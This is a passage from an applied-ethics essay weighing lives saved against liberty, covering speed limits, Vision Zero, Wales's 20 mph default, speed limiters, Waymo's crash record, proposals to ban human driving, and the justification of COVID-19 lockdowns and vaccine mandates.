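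The former Australian senator David Leyonhjelm (2026), in *Let the people set the speed limits*, thinks governments exaggerate the danger of speed. Australian road deaths fell from 30.4 per 100,000 people in 1970 to under 5 in 2025, mostly, he says, because of seat belts, better roads and cars, and limits on drink-driving. Speed limits changed little. He adds that most of Europe has higher limits than Australia and fewer deaths, and that parts of the German autobahn have no limit. These facts show that a country can save many lives without slowing anyone down, but slowing people down might still save more. Europe's roads differ from Australia's in too many other ways for the comparison to rule that out, and Leyonhjelm himself blames Australia's death rate partly on long distances and slow ambulances. Although he presents this as a case for freedom, most of it disputes premise 1.

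### Does a target of zero make life priceless?

In 1995 Sweden's transport minister asked the country's new director of traffic safety how many road deaths Sweden should aim for in the long run, and the director said zero. Two years later parliament adopted Vision Zero, the policy that nobody should die or be seriously injured in traffic. The Swedish Transport Administration's *This is Vision Zero* compares roads with workplaces, railways and airlines, where "it goes without saying that no deaths should occur".

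The policy's designers started from the assumption that people will always make mistakes, so engineers should build roads on which a mistake doesn't kill. They worked out safe speeds from what a human body can survive:

- 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians
- 50 km/h at ordinary junctions, where cars can hit each other from the side
- 70 km/h on roads with no barrier between opposing lanes
- 100 km/h or more on roads with a barrier

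They also favoured roundabouts over traffic lights. Drivers may crash more often at a roundabout, but the crashes happen at low speed and at an angle, and far fewer drivers die.

Much of this avoids the conflict between lives and liberty. A central barrier restricts drivers only by preventing overtaking in a few places, and it lets the road safely have a higher speed limit. Barriers can save both lives and time, though the government has to pay for them.

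The objection to a target of zero deaths is that it gives life infinite value. One of the policy's architects wrote in 1997 that whenever a new road, car design or rule could save a life, the opportunity "must always be taken", unless something more cost-effective would bring the same benefit. Read literally, this is the any-life version of the argument. Rune Elvik, a road-safety researcher, objected in 1999 that putting road safety first would take money from other lifesaving measures, so total deaths might rise. Leyonhjelm says Australia could reach its own target of zero by 2050 only if everybody walked, and that some walkers would still have heart attacks.

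Defenders reply that a country can aim to prevent every death without spending unlimited money on it. The police treat every manslaughter as a failure rather than aiming for an economically ideal number, yet no country spends all its money on preventing them. Similarly, Sweden didn't close its roads when it adopted its goal in 1997. Its officials accept compromises between safety and cost, but regard them as temporary and look for ways to improve on them, whereas an economist might call the same compromise optimal and stop looking.

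They also say that the target is meant to assign responsibility. Officials used to blame road users for about 95 per cent of crashes, and concluded that road users should behave better. Under Vision Zero, drivers must still obey the rules, but if they predictably fail to, the people who design roads and cars have to find a solution. This is an improvement, because a crash can have several causes, and it is often easier to build a barrier than to stop drivers from falling asleep.

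These replies do answer the charge that Vision Zero treats life as priceless, but they leave open how many lives saved are enough. An official with the money for either ten kilometres of barrier or a new cancer ward still has to decide how much preventing a road death is worth, and knowing that the compromise is temporary doesn't help her. The comparison with airlines doesn't settle the question either, since the FAA decided against requiring child seats on planes on the grounds that the rule would lead to road deaths.

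Sweden now has one of the lowest road death rates in the world, about 2.2 per 100,000 people a year by Leyonhjelm's figures, compared with about 12.4 in the United States. But Britain and Japan are close behind at 2.5 and 2.6, so the target can't be the only reason for Sweden's low rate.

### Wales at 20 mph

On 17 September 2023 Wales lowered the default speed limit on restricted roads, mostly streets in built-up areas, from 30 to 20 mph. *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) reports that the length of road with a 20 mph limit grew from about 870 km to 13,000 km.

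Transport for Wales' *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* (2024) reports that by April 2024 the average speed at the monitored sites had fallen by 4.3 mph, less than the 10 mph cut in the limit, and that the share of vehicles travelling at 24 mph or less had risen from 20 to 58 per cent. ETSC's *Wales’ first full year of 20 mph default limits* (2025) puts that share at 54 per cent the following winter, so nearly half of drivers were still going more than 4 mph over the limit.

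The Welsh Government (2023) found "minimal impact on journey times" in the eight areas that tried the limit first. The small drop in speeds may explain this. Slowing from 30 to 20 mph adds a minute to each mile, but slowing by 4.3 mph, say from 29 to 24.7, adds only about 22 seconds, and less where drivers already spend much of the trip waiting at junctions.

The government's latest casualty figures, published in October 2026, cover April to June. They combine 20 and 30 mph roads because so many roads moved from one group to the other that separate figures would not be comparable.

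| 20 and 30 mph roads in Wales | April–June 2023 | April–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 477 | 299 | −37% |
| People injured or killed | 584 | 378 | −35% |

The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* calls these the lowest figures on record outside the pandemic. But the same release reports that collisions on these roads fell by 22 per cent between spring 2025 and spring 2026, although the 20 mph limit was in force throughout, and that collisions on all Welsh roads fell by 19 per cent. Something besides the new limit must therefore be reducing collisions, or at least the number the police record. Peters (2026), in *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record*, notes that government statisticians have questioned South Wales Police's injury records.

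A comparison with the rest of Britain is more informative, since better cars and a change in the weather would affect England and Scotland too. *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?*, by the Welsh parliament's research service, Senedd Research, made that comparison. In a passage quoted by Highways Magazine, it concluded that the policy seems to have reduced collisions and casualties, with "greater reductions in Wales than elsewhere in Great Britain", but that it is still early. Transport for Wales wants at least three years of collision data before judging the policy, and the government expects its final evaluation in 2029.

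Peters (2026), in *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped*, reports that the party Reform supports its case by pointing to the 1,361 people who died or were seriously injured in Wales in 2025. But this national total includes motorways and country roads where the limit never changed, so it can't show that the policy failed on the streets it covers.

If the limit caused the whole fall since 2023, it prevents 206 casualties a quarter, or about 820 a year. If two million people each drive two miles a day on these roads and lose 22 seconds a mile, together they lose nearly 9 million hours a year, or about 10,800 for each casualty prevented. The case for the limit therefore depends heavily on how serious the prevented injuries are, since 10,800 hours is a lot of time to lose to prevent a sprained wrist but very little to prevent a death. The headline percentages don't show how serious the injuries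 were. The case also depends on benefits unrelated to crashes, such as quieter streets and parents letting their children walk to school.

### Should the car enforce the limit?

If half of drivers ignore a speed limit, a government can install more cameras or require cars to have technology that discourages speeding. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) uses satellite positioning, digital maps or a camera that reads road signs to work out the local limit. The European Union has required a form of it on all new cars since July 2024. The minimum standard is a passive system, which warns drivers who exceed the limit but doesn't stop them (Sonkin, 2026, *My Brother Died Because No One Could Stop a Super Speeder*). If a carmaker fits a system that limits the car's speed, the driver can override it by pressing harder on the accelerator or switch it off for the rest of the trip.

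Several American jurisdictions have chosen active devices, which prevent a car from exceeding the limit, but only for drivers with a record of dangerous speeding. Washington, D.C., passed the first such law in 2024. Virginia and Washington State followed in 2025, and six more states in 2026. Virginia's programme, the first to cover a whole state, began on 1 July 2026.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed House Bill 4948 on 26 June 2026 (Families for Safe Streets' *Governor JB Pritzker Signs Landmark “Stop Super Speeders” Bill into Law* (2026)), and its speed-limiter programme starts in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4948*, a driver loses her licence for a year if she is convicted twice in 12 months for driving at least 26 mph over the limit. She can drive again immediately if she fits a limiter, and the suspension ends after six months if she follows the rules. The limiter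 is compulsory for 12 months after a second suspension and 24 months after a third. She pays for the device unless she can't afford it, and the company that runs it may use her location only to check that she is complying.

Elvik's colleague Beate Elvebakk has argued that devices like speed limiters restrict people more than laws do. A driver can still break a speed limit and risk a fine, but a limiter makes speeding impossible. On Hillel Steiner's view, only the limiter takes away any freedom.

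The objection seems weak for repeat offenders. The limiter removes an option that the driver has no right to use, because she uses it to endanger other people, and she has had a trial. The usual punishment is to forbid her to drive at all, so the limiter is the less restrictive means. She can still go to work or visit her mother at any hour. The limiter may also protect other people better than suspension does, since the bill's sponsors estimate that 75 per cent of drivers with suspended licences keep driving. But drivers who ignore a suspension might also borrow a car without a limiter.

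Targeting dangerous drivers therefore answers most of the liberty objection, but it limits how many lives the law can save. *HB 4948 Passes*, by Ride Illinois, a cycling group that campaigned for the bill, says repeat speeders are up to five times as likely as other drivers to be in a serious or fatal crash. New York's law applies after 16 speed-camera tickets in a year, and the state expects it to cover about 10,000 drivers annually, fewer than one in a thousand of its roughly 12 million licensed drivers. Even if each of them is five times as dangerous as other drivers, they account for only about 0.4 per cent of serious crashes. The law can still be worthwhile, because it burdens few people and their repeated speeding justifies the burden.

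Such laws would have missed the driver who killed Sonkin's brother, Paul. Paul was 16 when a friend, also 16, drove him to soccer camp at 75 mph on a freeway with a 55 mph limit and lost control at the exit. In Illinois, that trip wouldn't even count towards having to install a limiter, because the friend was only 20 mph over. An active limiter in every car might have saved Paul, but it would also restrict millions of people who have never put anyone in much danger, and it would make a badly chosen limit far more burdensome. Many drivers ignored the 55 mph limit. If limiters had kept them to it, the limit might have saved more lives, but people would have lost several times as many hours.

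Letting drivers override a speed limiter is a reasonable compromise. The limiter still helps drivers who forget to check their speed, and someone rushing a passenger to hospital can choose to go faster. It will do little about people who speed on purpose, but a state can require them to use a stricter device.

### The record of self-driving cars

In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), the philosophers Sparrow and Howard suggested that people dislike speed limiters because a limiter makes a car worse for its driver. A self-driving car, by contrast, lets its owner read or sleep on the way. If it also kills fewer people, the public might accept it without feeling they had lost anything.

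The best data come from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, they had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58), 82 per cent fewer that caused any injury, and 93 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian. These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

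Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rates from police reports and mileage in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where the robotaxis drive most. They raised the human rate for injury crashes because roughly a third of these are never reported to the police. They did not adjust the rate for serious injuries, so the 95 per cent figure may be slightly too low. Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation.

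The comparison is with the average driver, which includes drunk people, tired people and people in old cars. A careful, sober driver in a new car would have a better record than that average. Waymo also couldn't adjust for the time of day, and its cities get hardly any snow. Deaths are too rare to compare well, because American drivers would average only three or four in 271 million miles. But the difference in injuries is far too large to be due to chance.

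### Lives saved as an argument against a rule

In *Laws Against Self-Driving Cars Kill* (July 2026), the journalist John Stossel uses the lives-saved argument to attack a restriction. Luis Sepulveda, a New York state senator, wants a law requiring a human driver in every vehicle for hire. Stossel tells him that this law would kill more people than three famous serial killers did, because cars with human drivers kill about 100 Americans a day.

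Opposing the ban favours both liberty and safety, since without it passengers could choose a safer ride. That makes this a stronger use of the argument than most, but the figure of 100 deaths a day is misleading. The bill covers only taxis and similar services in one state, and most of those deaths don't involve them. Stossel's ally Adam Thierer says that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes, but a computer wouldn't necessarily prevent that many. It might make errors of its own, and a better road might have prevented some of the same crashes.

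Sepulveda's main concern is that over 100,000 people could lose their jobs almost overnight. A job matters much more than a few minutes of convenience, so even someone who believes in limited aggregation might count those losses against some deaths. But protecting the drivers doesn't require keeping more dangerous cars on the road. Sepulveda himself suggests that Waymo should pay for the disruption, and a tax on robotaxi rides could fund retraining and pensions.

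### Should people still be allowed to drive?

Sparrow and Howard go much further than Stossel. They argue that once driverless cars are safer for third parties than human drivers, driving should be illegal. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it. We tolerate the risk of ordinary driving because we can't get around as conveniently without it. When a driverless car can make the same trip more safely, driving it yourself adds a risk that isn't needed for convenient travel. Most of us already think drunk drivers are wrong to add needless risk, and a sober human driver would then be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". Sparrow and Howard expect the law to change accordingly, perhaps after an injured pedestrian sues a driver who could have let the car drive.

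Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, reach a similar conclusion. They think that the risks of traffic are too large to ignore, and that people accept such risks only if they get something in return. They would ban human drivers from regular traffic if driverless cars become significantly safer, but they also look for a way to accommodate people who love driving. Those people could drive on a private track, for example.

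The legal site Verdict (2016) compares a ban on human driving with earlier safety standards. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, and nobody now thinks that people should be free to sell cars without them. But a ban on driving, unlike a turn signal requirement, takes away an activity that some people enjoy and others depend on. Dakota Digital Academy's *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* objects that showing self-driving cars to be permissible, or even good, does not show that everybody must use them, and that a duty that limits freedom so much needs extraordinary evidence.

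Waymo's figures give an idea of how much a ban on human driving might achieve. Its cars injured pedestrians in 87 fewer crashes than human drivers would have over 271.3 million miles. At 10,000 miles a year, one person who gave up driving in the cities where Waymo operates would prevent about one such crash every 300 years. Although she might reasonably say that her pleasure in driving is worth such a small risk, a pedestrian faces the risk from every driver in the city and gets nothing from their enjoyment. When the only benefit of human driving is pleasure, the pedestrian has the stronger complaint, and the harm principle supports the ban.

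For most people that isn't yet the only benefit. Robotaxis serve only a few cities, and someone who lives on a farm or can't afford a new car would lose her job or her independence if she had to stop driving. A ban now would heavily restrict the people with the fewest alternatives.

Even when everyone can use a driverless car, the state should ask how much of the benefit it could get by less restrictive means before it bans human driving. People could still drive cars that brake for pedestrians, won't start for a drunk driver and keep to the speed limit. If such cars were nearly as safe as driverless ones, a ban would save few additional lives. A ban should therefore be compared with the safest form of human driving that a government could require, and nobody has good data on that yet.

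## When may healthy people be confined or vaccinated to protect others?

Unlike a driver, who can check the speedometer and slow down, a person carrying a virus may feel well and endanger others just by breathing near them. Officials can't easily tell who the carriers are either, so when they confine a whole population, most of the people they confine couldn't have infected anybody that day.

The danger each person poses depends on how far along the chain of infection we count. Suppose that 1 per cent of people have the virus, that each of them infects 2.4 others, and that 0.9 per cent of infections are fatal. Researchers at Imperial College London used the last two figures in their March 2020 forecasts for Britain.

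| Expected deaths | From a known carrier | From someone with a 1% chance of being a carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Among the people she infects directly | 0.022 (1 in 46) | 0.0002 (1 in 4,600) |
| After five rounds of infection | 1.2 | 0.012 (1 in 82) |

The harm principle permits some restriction in all four cases, because all the danger is to other people. But the largest figure is more than 5,000 times the smallest, and the burden a government could reasonably impose presumably varies too.

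### Threats without fault

In *Health Policy and Innocent Threats*, Kamm (2024) uses "innocent threat" to mean a person who endangers others but isn't morally responsible for it. The standard example is a man whom a villain hurls at you. Somebody who unknowingly spreads a virus is nearly as innocent, though she did choose to go out. She becomes less innocent the longer a pandemic lasts, because she can be expected to know more about the danger and how to reduce it.

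Kamm thinks that people who endanger others, even innocently, have a greater responsibility to avoid harming them than the others have to avoid being harmed. If an epileptic might hit someone during a seizure, he should take precautions, even if the other person could protect herself just as easily or slightly more easily. The public health scholar Nancy Kass seems to disagree. She says disease reporting is unfair because it burdens the sick for the benefit of the healthy, and she would accept it only when the benefits are important and no less burdensome method exists. Kamm replies that a carrier who wears a mask is only refraining from making others worse off, not benefiting them. By contrast, a government would be forcing some people to help others if it ordered vaccinated people to go out and mix so that those who can't have the vaccine were surrounded by immune neighbours.

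This is a good answer to protesters who say that they have no duty to help strangers. It doesn't settle how much they must do to avoid harming strangers, and Kamm sets a limit on that. The hurled man should swerve into a wall if that would only break his leg, but he needn't swerve to his death. The limit applies to a carrier too, because a lockdown can leave her much worse off than she would be if there were nobody to infect. Potential victims must also accept some burdens. If a carrier can't breathe properly in a mask that protects others, those others may have to wear protective masks.

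But most people in a lockdown aren't carriers. Suppose the villain will hurl one of a hundred people at you, and nobody knows which. It seems fine to make all hundred stand still for a minute, but not to break all their legs, even if it would be fine to break the leg of one man you knew was coming. So Kamm's account supports isolating people who test positive much more strongly than confining everyone. She also accepts that the low risk to each potential victim may count in favour of lifting a lockdown, even when the total number of deaths would be the same.

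### Three arguments for staying at home

In *Justifying Lockdown*, Barry and Lazar (2020) consider three reasons why a state might impose the burdens of a lockdown on people who would rather go out.

The first is that everyone has better prospects with the lockdown. This is unlikely to be true of a healthy 20-year-old who loses her job, and even if it is true, it is a paternalistic reason, which she could reject by saying she accepts the risk. The second is that people should bear some burdens when others will gain much more. Barry and Lazar agree, and think this justifies requiring a contact-tracing app, which takes a little privacy from most people. This reason becomes less convincing as the burden grows.

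Their third argument is that the state may stop people from imposing excessive risks on others. Barry and Lazar think that you must bear a much greater cost to avoid severely endangering people than to benefit them, so this argument can support heavier restrictions. They consider four objections to it:

- The chance that you will kill any particular person is tiny.
- Later infections in the chain depend on other people's choices.
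- If others keep going out, your victims will catch the virus anyway.
- People who go out accept the risk, and impose the same risk on you.

They answer the first two by saying that the total risk matters as well as the risk to each person, and that you can foresee the later infections. They answer the fourth by pointing out that many people, especially poor people, can't protect themselves by staying in. These replies are reasonable, but their answer to the third is weaker. They say that each of us should at least signal a willingness to cooperate, which is a small benefit compared with losing a job.

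A government has a better answer, because its order changes what everyone does. As Silva and colleagues note, cutting your contacts can leave you worse off, yet everybody can benefit if everybody does it. Suppose each person who stays at home loses 3 units of well-being and gives other people 5 units in total. Nobody has a selfish reason to stay in, but if they all do, each loses 3 and gains 5 on average, so a state might need to use compulsion. If the 20-year-old gains only 1 unit instead of 5, however, she still ends up worse off, and the case for confining her still depends on the harm she might do to others.

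Barry and Lazar add that a government can reduce the burdens of a lockdown by paying people who can't work or spending more on the young afterwards. The same lockdown could therefore be justified in a country that replaces lost wages but not in one that lets people lose their homes.

### The tests that courts apply

Lawyers usually ask whether a measure is necessary, whether its benefits are in proportion to its burdens, whether a less restrictive measure would work, and when it will end. American courts were much less demanding when they first ruled on compulsory vaccination.

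In 1902 smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the board of health ordered everyone who hadn't been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. It compared the law to self-defence by a community, and said that liberty doesn't include a right to be free from restraint at all times. It also said that courts could step in if officials acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what public safety required, and it left open an exemption for adults whose health the vaccine would seriously damage.

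The judges hardly examined whether compulsory vaccination would save lives. The trial court had refused to hear Jacobson's evidence against vaccination, and the Supreme Court agreed that choosing between medical theories was the legislature's job. The Court's opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) quotes a New York ruling that courts must accept what people believe promotes the common welfare, "whether it does in fact or not". Legislators were right about smallpox vaccine, but that standard would also protect a useless measure that most people believed in. In 1927 the Supreme Court relied on *Jacobson* to let Virginia sterilise a woman against her will, saying the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes".

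Later standards are stricter. The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in 1984, allow a state to limit some rights to deal with a serious threat to health. Director and Freiman's *Civil Liberties in a Lockdown* quotes passages under which the state must use "no more restrictive means than are required", and emergency measures must be proportionate and last only as long as strictly necessary.

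In *Vavřička v. Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights applied a test of this kind to childhood vaccines. Pavel Vavřička had refused to have his two teenage children vaccinated against polio, hepatitis B and tetanus, and the authorities fined him about €110. Other families had lost places at nursery school. The court ruled by sixteen votes to one that the Czech rules were a proportionate way to protect children, including those who can't be vaccinated. It reached this decision partly because the authorities had not vaccinated any child by force, the fine was modest, and unvaccinated children could still go to primary school.

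### When a court won't count the lives

In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, told most employers with at least 100 staff to require COVID-19 vaccination. Employers could instead let unvaccinated workers wear a mask and take a weekly test. OSHA estimated that the rule would save over 6,500 lives and prevent more than 250,000 hospitalisations in six months. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, 6,500 lives are worth about $92 billion, or $1,100 for each of the 84 million workers covered.

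In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule for large employers without deciding whether its benefits outweighed its harms. States and employers had predicted billions of dollars in costs and hundreds of thousands of resignations, while the government had cited the lives the rule would save. "It is not our role to weigh such tradeoffs," the majority wrote. It reasoned that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace dangers, whereas most people can catch COVID-19 anywhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring, said the central question was "Who decides?" The three dissenters saw no reason to doubt OSHA's estimate of the lives saved, and argued that workers have little control over whom they share a workspace with.

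The decision adds another kind of objection to premise 4, the claim that nothing else forbids the measure. A rule can save enough lives and respect everyone's rights but still be unlawful because the wrong body made it. Even if the rule had saved ten times as many lives, OSHA would still have needed a power that Congress hadn't given it. The objection doesn't affect the moral case for the rule, since Congress or a state could have passed a similar one.

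The Court also voted five to four to approve a vaccine rule for health-care workers (Washington Monthly, 2022). That rule is easier to defend morally too, because patients are unusually vulnerable and can't choose who treats them.

| Case | Who had to be vaccinated | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jacobson* | Adults in a city with a smallpox outbreak | $5 fine | Upheld |
| *Vavřička* | Czech children | Fine of about €110, or no nursery place | Upheld |
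| The OSHA case | Workers at large employers, unless the employer allowed masks and tests | Removal from the workplace | Blocked |

### Four conditions for a lockdown

Director and Freiman reject the idea that governments should minimise deaths no matter what else is sacrificed. They set four conditions that a lockdown must meet to overcome the presumption against it. It must be short, it must aim at public health and not be a pretext for targeting particular groups, it must do much more good than harm, and there must be no less restrictive way to achieve a comparable result. They think it uncertain whether the COVID-19 lockdowns met any of the four.

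On the first point, they warn that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. The United States kept using surveillance powers adopted after the September 2001 attacks for many years, and Viktor Orbán used the pandemic to extend his powers in Hungary. The worry was sensible in 2020, but almost every government had lifted its stay-at-home orders by the end of 2022. The more likely danger was that a lockdown people had agreed to for weeks would last for months.

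Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Covid Heterodoxy in Three Layers*, thinks that the case for a lockdown depends on how long it lasts. The worst case for a two-week lockdown is not very terrible, but after several months the worst cases include ruined businesses and poor children who never catch up at school. He complains that governments planned for the worst the virus might do while making optimistic assumptions about the lockdowns. That is a mistake in reasoning whichever side turns out to be right. A government that uses pessimistic estimates of deaths should also use pessimistic estimates of lost schooling.

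He doesn't think basic liberties are absolute. But much else that people do depends on being able to move around, see friends and protest, so losing these liberties should count as a separate harm and not just as lost income or happiness. He is less troubled by a night-time curfew, because people can do the same things during the day.

Enforcement can be a further burden. Godfrey-Smith describes two English women whom police fined for driving five miles to walk together, though the police later backed down. In Australia, police handcuffed a pregnant woman at home for promoting an anti-lockdown protest on Facebook, although her post asked people to wear masks and keep their distance. Arresting her restricted political speech as well as movement, and it is hard to see how the arrest was the least restrictive way to prevent infections.

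Melbourne provides the clearest test of the second condition. In July 2020 the state government confined about 3,000 people, many of them immigrants, in public housing towers without warning, some for 14 days. The outbreak in the buildings was real, but residents couldn't go out even to buy food, while people elsewhere in the city could. The state's ombudsman later concluded that the lack of notice had breached their human rights. The premier said the government had taken the steps experts thought necessary "to save lives". That aim might justify isolating the towers, but not failing to give people a few hours to collect their medicine.

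### How much evidence does a government owe?

Nobody knew in March 2020 how well lockdowns would work. Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020), in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, argue that leaders imposed lockdowns based on poor data and models, and compare this to imprisoning a defendant without good evidence. They don't claim that staying open would have been better, and in a summary on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2020), they accept that letting the virus spread was risky too. But they start from a presumption in favour of liberty and demand a stronger justification for a heavier restriction.

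Van Basshuysen and White (2021), in *Were Lockdowns Justified*, reply that many of the facts in this argument are wrong:

- The critics cited an early World Health Organization fatality rate of 3.4 per cent, but the Imperial model assumed 0.9 per cent.
- They called the model's forecast of demand for intensive care too pessimistic. In the scenario closest to what Britain did, it predicted a peak of about 4,000 beds, and patients filled about 3,900 in England alone.
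- They said that Neil Ferguson's group had predicted 136,000 deaths from the human form of mad cow disease. That was the top of a range that started at 63.
- They said there was no evidence that lockdowns worked, although several studies had appeared by early May.

The corrections are convincing, but the one about hospital beds shows only that the model was roughly right about what would happen *with* severe restrictions. The case for a lockdown also needs a forecast of what would happen without one, and the bed count can't test that. In a follow-up, *The Epistemic Duties of Philosophers* (2021), van Basshuysen and White point out that Imperial's figure of 2.2 million American deaths assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, which Ferguson himself said "was never really going to happen". They also stress that they weren't defending lockdowns, only showing that this argument against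 them fails.

The comparison with a trial has another weakness. A court can usually wait for more evidence while the defendant is on bail, but if infections double every four days, a government that waits two weeks will face eleven times as many. It therefore seems reasonable to act on weaker evidence at first. This justification weakens over time, because a government that has locked people down for two months has had two months to collect data. The longer the restriction lasts, the better the evidence for it should be, so Brennan and colleagues' objection to continuing lockdowns is stronger than their objection to starting them.

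### Saved, compared with what?

Estimates of the deaths that lockdowns prevented range from a few thousand to several million. Much of the difference comes from the counterfactual, meaning what the researchers assume would have happened otherwise. Take an invented country and four possible epidemics:

| What people and the government do | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes their behaviour | 100,000 |
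| People become careful, but there is no lockdown | 30,000 |
| People become careful, and there is a lockdown | 20,000 |
| The same lockdown starts a week earlier | 10,000 |

If the third row describes what happened, a minister can correctly say that the lockdown saved 80,000 lives, a critic that it saved 10,000, and an inquiry that delay caused 10,000 deaths.

Flaxman and colleagues (2020) made the best-known estimate of the first kind. They inferred the number of infections from recorded deaths in eleven European countries, and estimated how far transmission fell as each government measure began. They then calculated how many people would have died if the virus had kept spreading at its original rate. They concluded that the measures had averted about 3.1 million deaths by early May, mostly through lockdown. Critics objected that the model attributed the effects of any caution people had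 already adopted to government measures. Infections also fell in Sweden, which had no lockdown, so the model had to attribute an unusually large effect to milder measures there. The British government's early estimate, which Full Fact (2020) describes, likewise compared the spring lockdown with "doing nothing".

The economists Goolsbee and Syverson tried to separate the effect of legal restrictions from the effect of fear. They used mobile phone data to compare visits to shops and other businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits fell by about 60 per cent in the spring of 2020, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. Director and Freiman rightly conclude that the restrictions did less harm than their opponents think and less good than their supporters think. But Goolsbee and Syverson measured visits, not infections. If the few people the law kept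 at home would otherwise have gone to crowded bars, the law could have accounted for a far larger share of the deaths prevented than of the fall in visits.

A study that van Basshuysen and White discuss compared California with a "synthetic California", a weighted mixture of similar states that locked down at least five days later or not at all. It found that California's lockdown had prevented up to 1,661 deaths in its first weeks. This may be an underestimate, since some of the comparison states soon locked down too.

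Herby, Jonung and Hanke combined many studies in *Did lockdowns work* (2023), a book published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. They included only studies of actual deaths, not model forecasts, and excluded synthetic comparisons like the Californian one. Their main estimate is that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States in spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2 per cent, or about 10,000, compared with relying on recommendations. Another of their methods gives 10.7 per cent. Critics say that the rules for choosing studies favoured a low result, and that the book defines "lockdown" so broadly that a single compulsory measure counts as one. White and van Basshuysen, in *Whether lockdowns were successful remains a mystery*, deny that the dispute is purely about facts. They seem right, because data cannot settle whether closing schools and requiring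 masks should count as the same policy.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's figure of 23,000 extra deaths, published in November 2025, is based on the third kind of comparison. It comes from modelling in which locking down on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent. A lockdown that starts when few people have the virus can prevent many more deaths than the average lockdown did, and an average over many countries would hide this, so the figure contradicts Herby and his co-authors less directly than it seems to. But the estimate depends on the assumption that people would have obeyed as readily a week earlier, when hospitals were emptier and the danger seemed more remote.

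The Inquiry also thought that earlier, milder measures might have made a full lockdown unnecessary. Governments can lose their less restrictive options by waiting. Barry and Lazar had made the same point about testing and tracing in May 2020. A government that has waited too long may be justified in imposing a lockdown but still owe people an apology for letting it become necessary.

The best comparison for a law is the least restrictive policy that the government could actually have carried out. If masks, tests and sick pay would have kept deaths in the invented country to 22,000, the lockdown has to be justified by the 2,000 additional lives it saves, not by 80,000. Director and Freiman cite an estimate that a mask mandate could have prevented up to 74 per cent of the new infections that came with relaxing the American lockdowns. They also mention confining only vulnerable people. Godfrey-Smith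 would prefer to protect this group through voluntary help, such as paying older workers to stay at home. Either approach leaves more people free, but depends on keeping the virus away from old people who need carers.

Sweden comes closest to a real example. It kept schools open for most ages and relied largely on voluntary distancing. Godfrey-Smith reports about 7,000 excess deaths there in 2020, or 7 per cent above normal, which was better than Britain, France or Spain but worse than the other Nordic countries. Each side can therefore cite the comparison that favours it. The Nordic comparison is probably fairer because those countries are more alike, but even that suggests the harm was moderate, not catastrophic.

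### The price of a year indoors

Costs need a counterfactual too. The economist Douglas Allen estimated that Canada's lockdowns had cost 6.3 million years of life by March 2021. He didn't mean that people had died. Following Bryan Caplan, he assumed that a year of pandemic life was worth only five-sixths of a normal one, so 38 million Canadians each lost two months. Allen then compared this with two estimates of the years of life saved, as Director and Freiman report:

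| Without lockdowns | Years of life saved | Cost ÷ benefit | Lockdowns break even if they make a year worse by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths as in the Imperial model | 1.74 million | 3.6 | 4.6% |
| 10% more deaths than actually occurred | 22,333 | 282 | 0.06%, or about five hours |

The last column is the years saved divided by 38 million. On the first row's figures, the lockdowns were a mistake if they made life more than 4.6 per cent worse, and it is easy to believe that a year without friends or work did so. Allen's argument therefore doesn't depend much on the exact figure of one-sixth.

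This comparison attributes all of the year's losses to the lockdowns, but Canadians would have cancelled many dinners and holidays anyway. If only a tenth of the loss was due to the law, it falls to 630,000 years, well below the 1.74 million years of benefit in the first row. But if people would have stayed at home anyway, the lockdowns also saved fewer than 1.74 million years. Allen's first row compares the losses from the whole pandemic with the benefits of stopping an epidemic in which nobody takes care, and neither is a good estimate of what the law did.

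### A few minutes and a needle

Vaccination takes a few minutes, whereas the stay-at-home order in the earlier comparison confined each person for 896 hours. If a vaccine lets a country avoid a lockdown, requiring it might be the less restrictive policy. But a vaccine enters the body and, as one judge said of the OSHA rule, a vaccination "cannot be undone at the end of the workday". If we should presume in favour of people's control over their own bodies, a mandate needs a good reason even though vaccination takes so little time.

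A compulsory vaccine doesn't use people as a compulsory bone marrow donation would have used David Shimp, because it only stops them from endangering others. Kamm adds that a vaccine usually benefits the person who receives it, so preventing her from threatening others may leave her no worse off overall. Kamm's point is about the size of the burden, not a paternalistic reason for imposing it. It won't satisfy someone who objects mainly to being compelled, but it does distinguish a vaccine from a lockdown, which leaves many people worse off.

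Other philosophers appeal to a duty of easy rescue, such as the duty to save a drowning child when you would only get your shoes wet. But one more vaccination hardly ever saves a life. Alberto Giubilini, Thomas Douglas and Julian Savulescu answered in 2018 that the duty belongs to the community, which can protect vulnerable people with little burden on each member, and that each of us should do a fair share. This explains why it is wrong to rely on everyone else's vaccinations. It doesn't settle whether the state may enforce the duty, which was also a separate question in Shimp's case.

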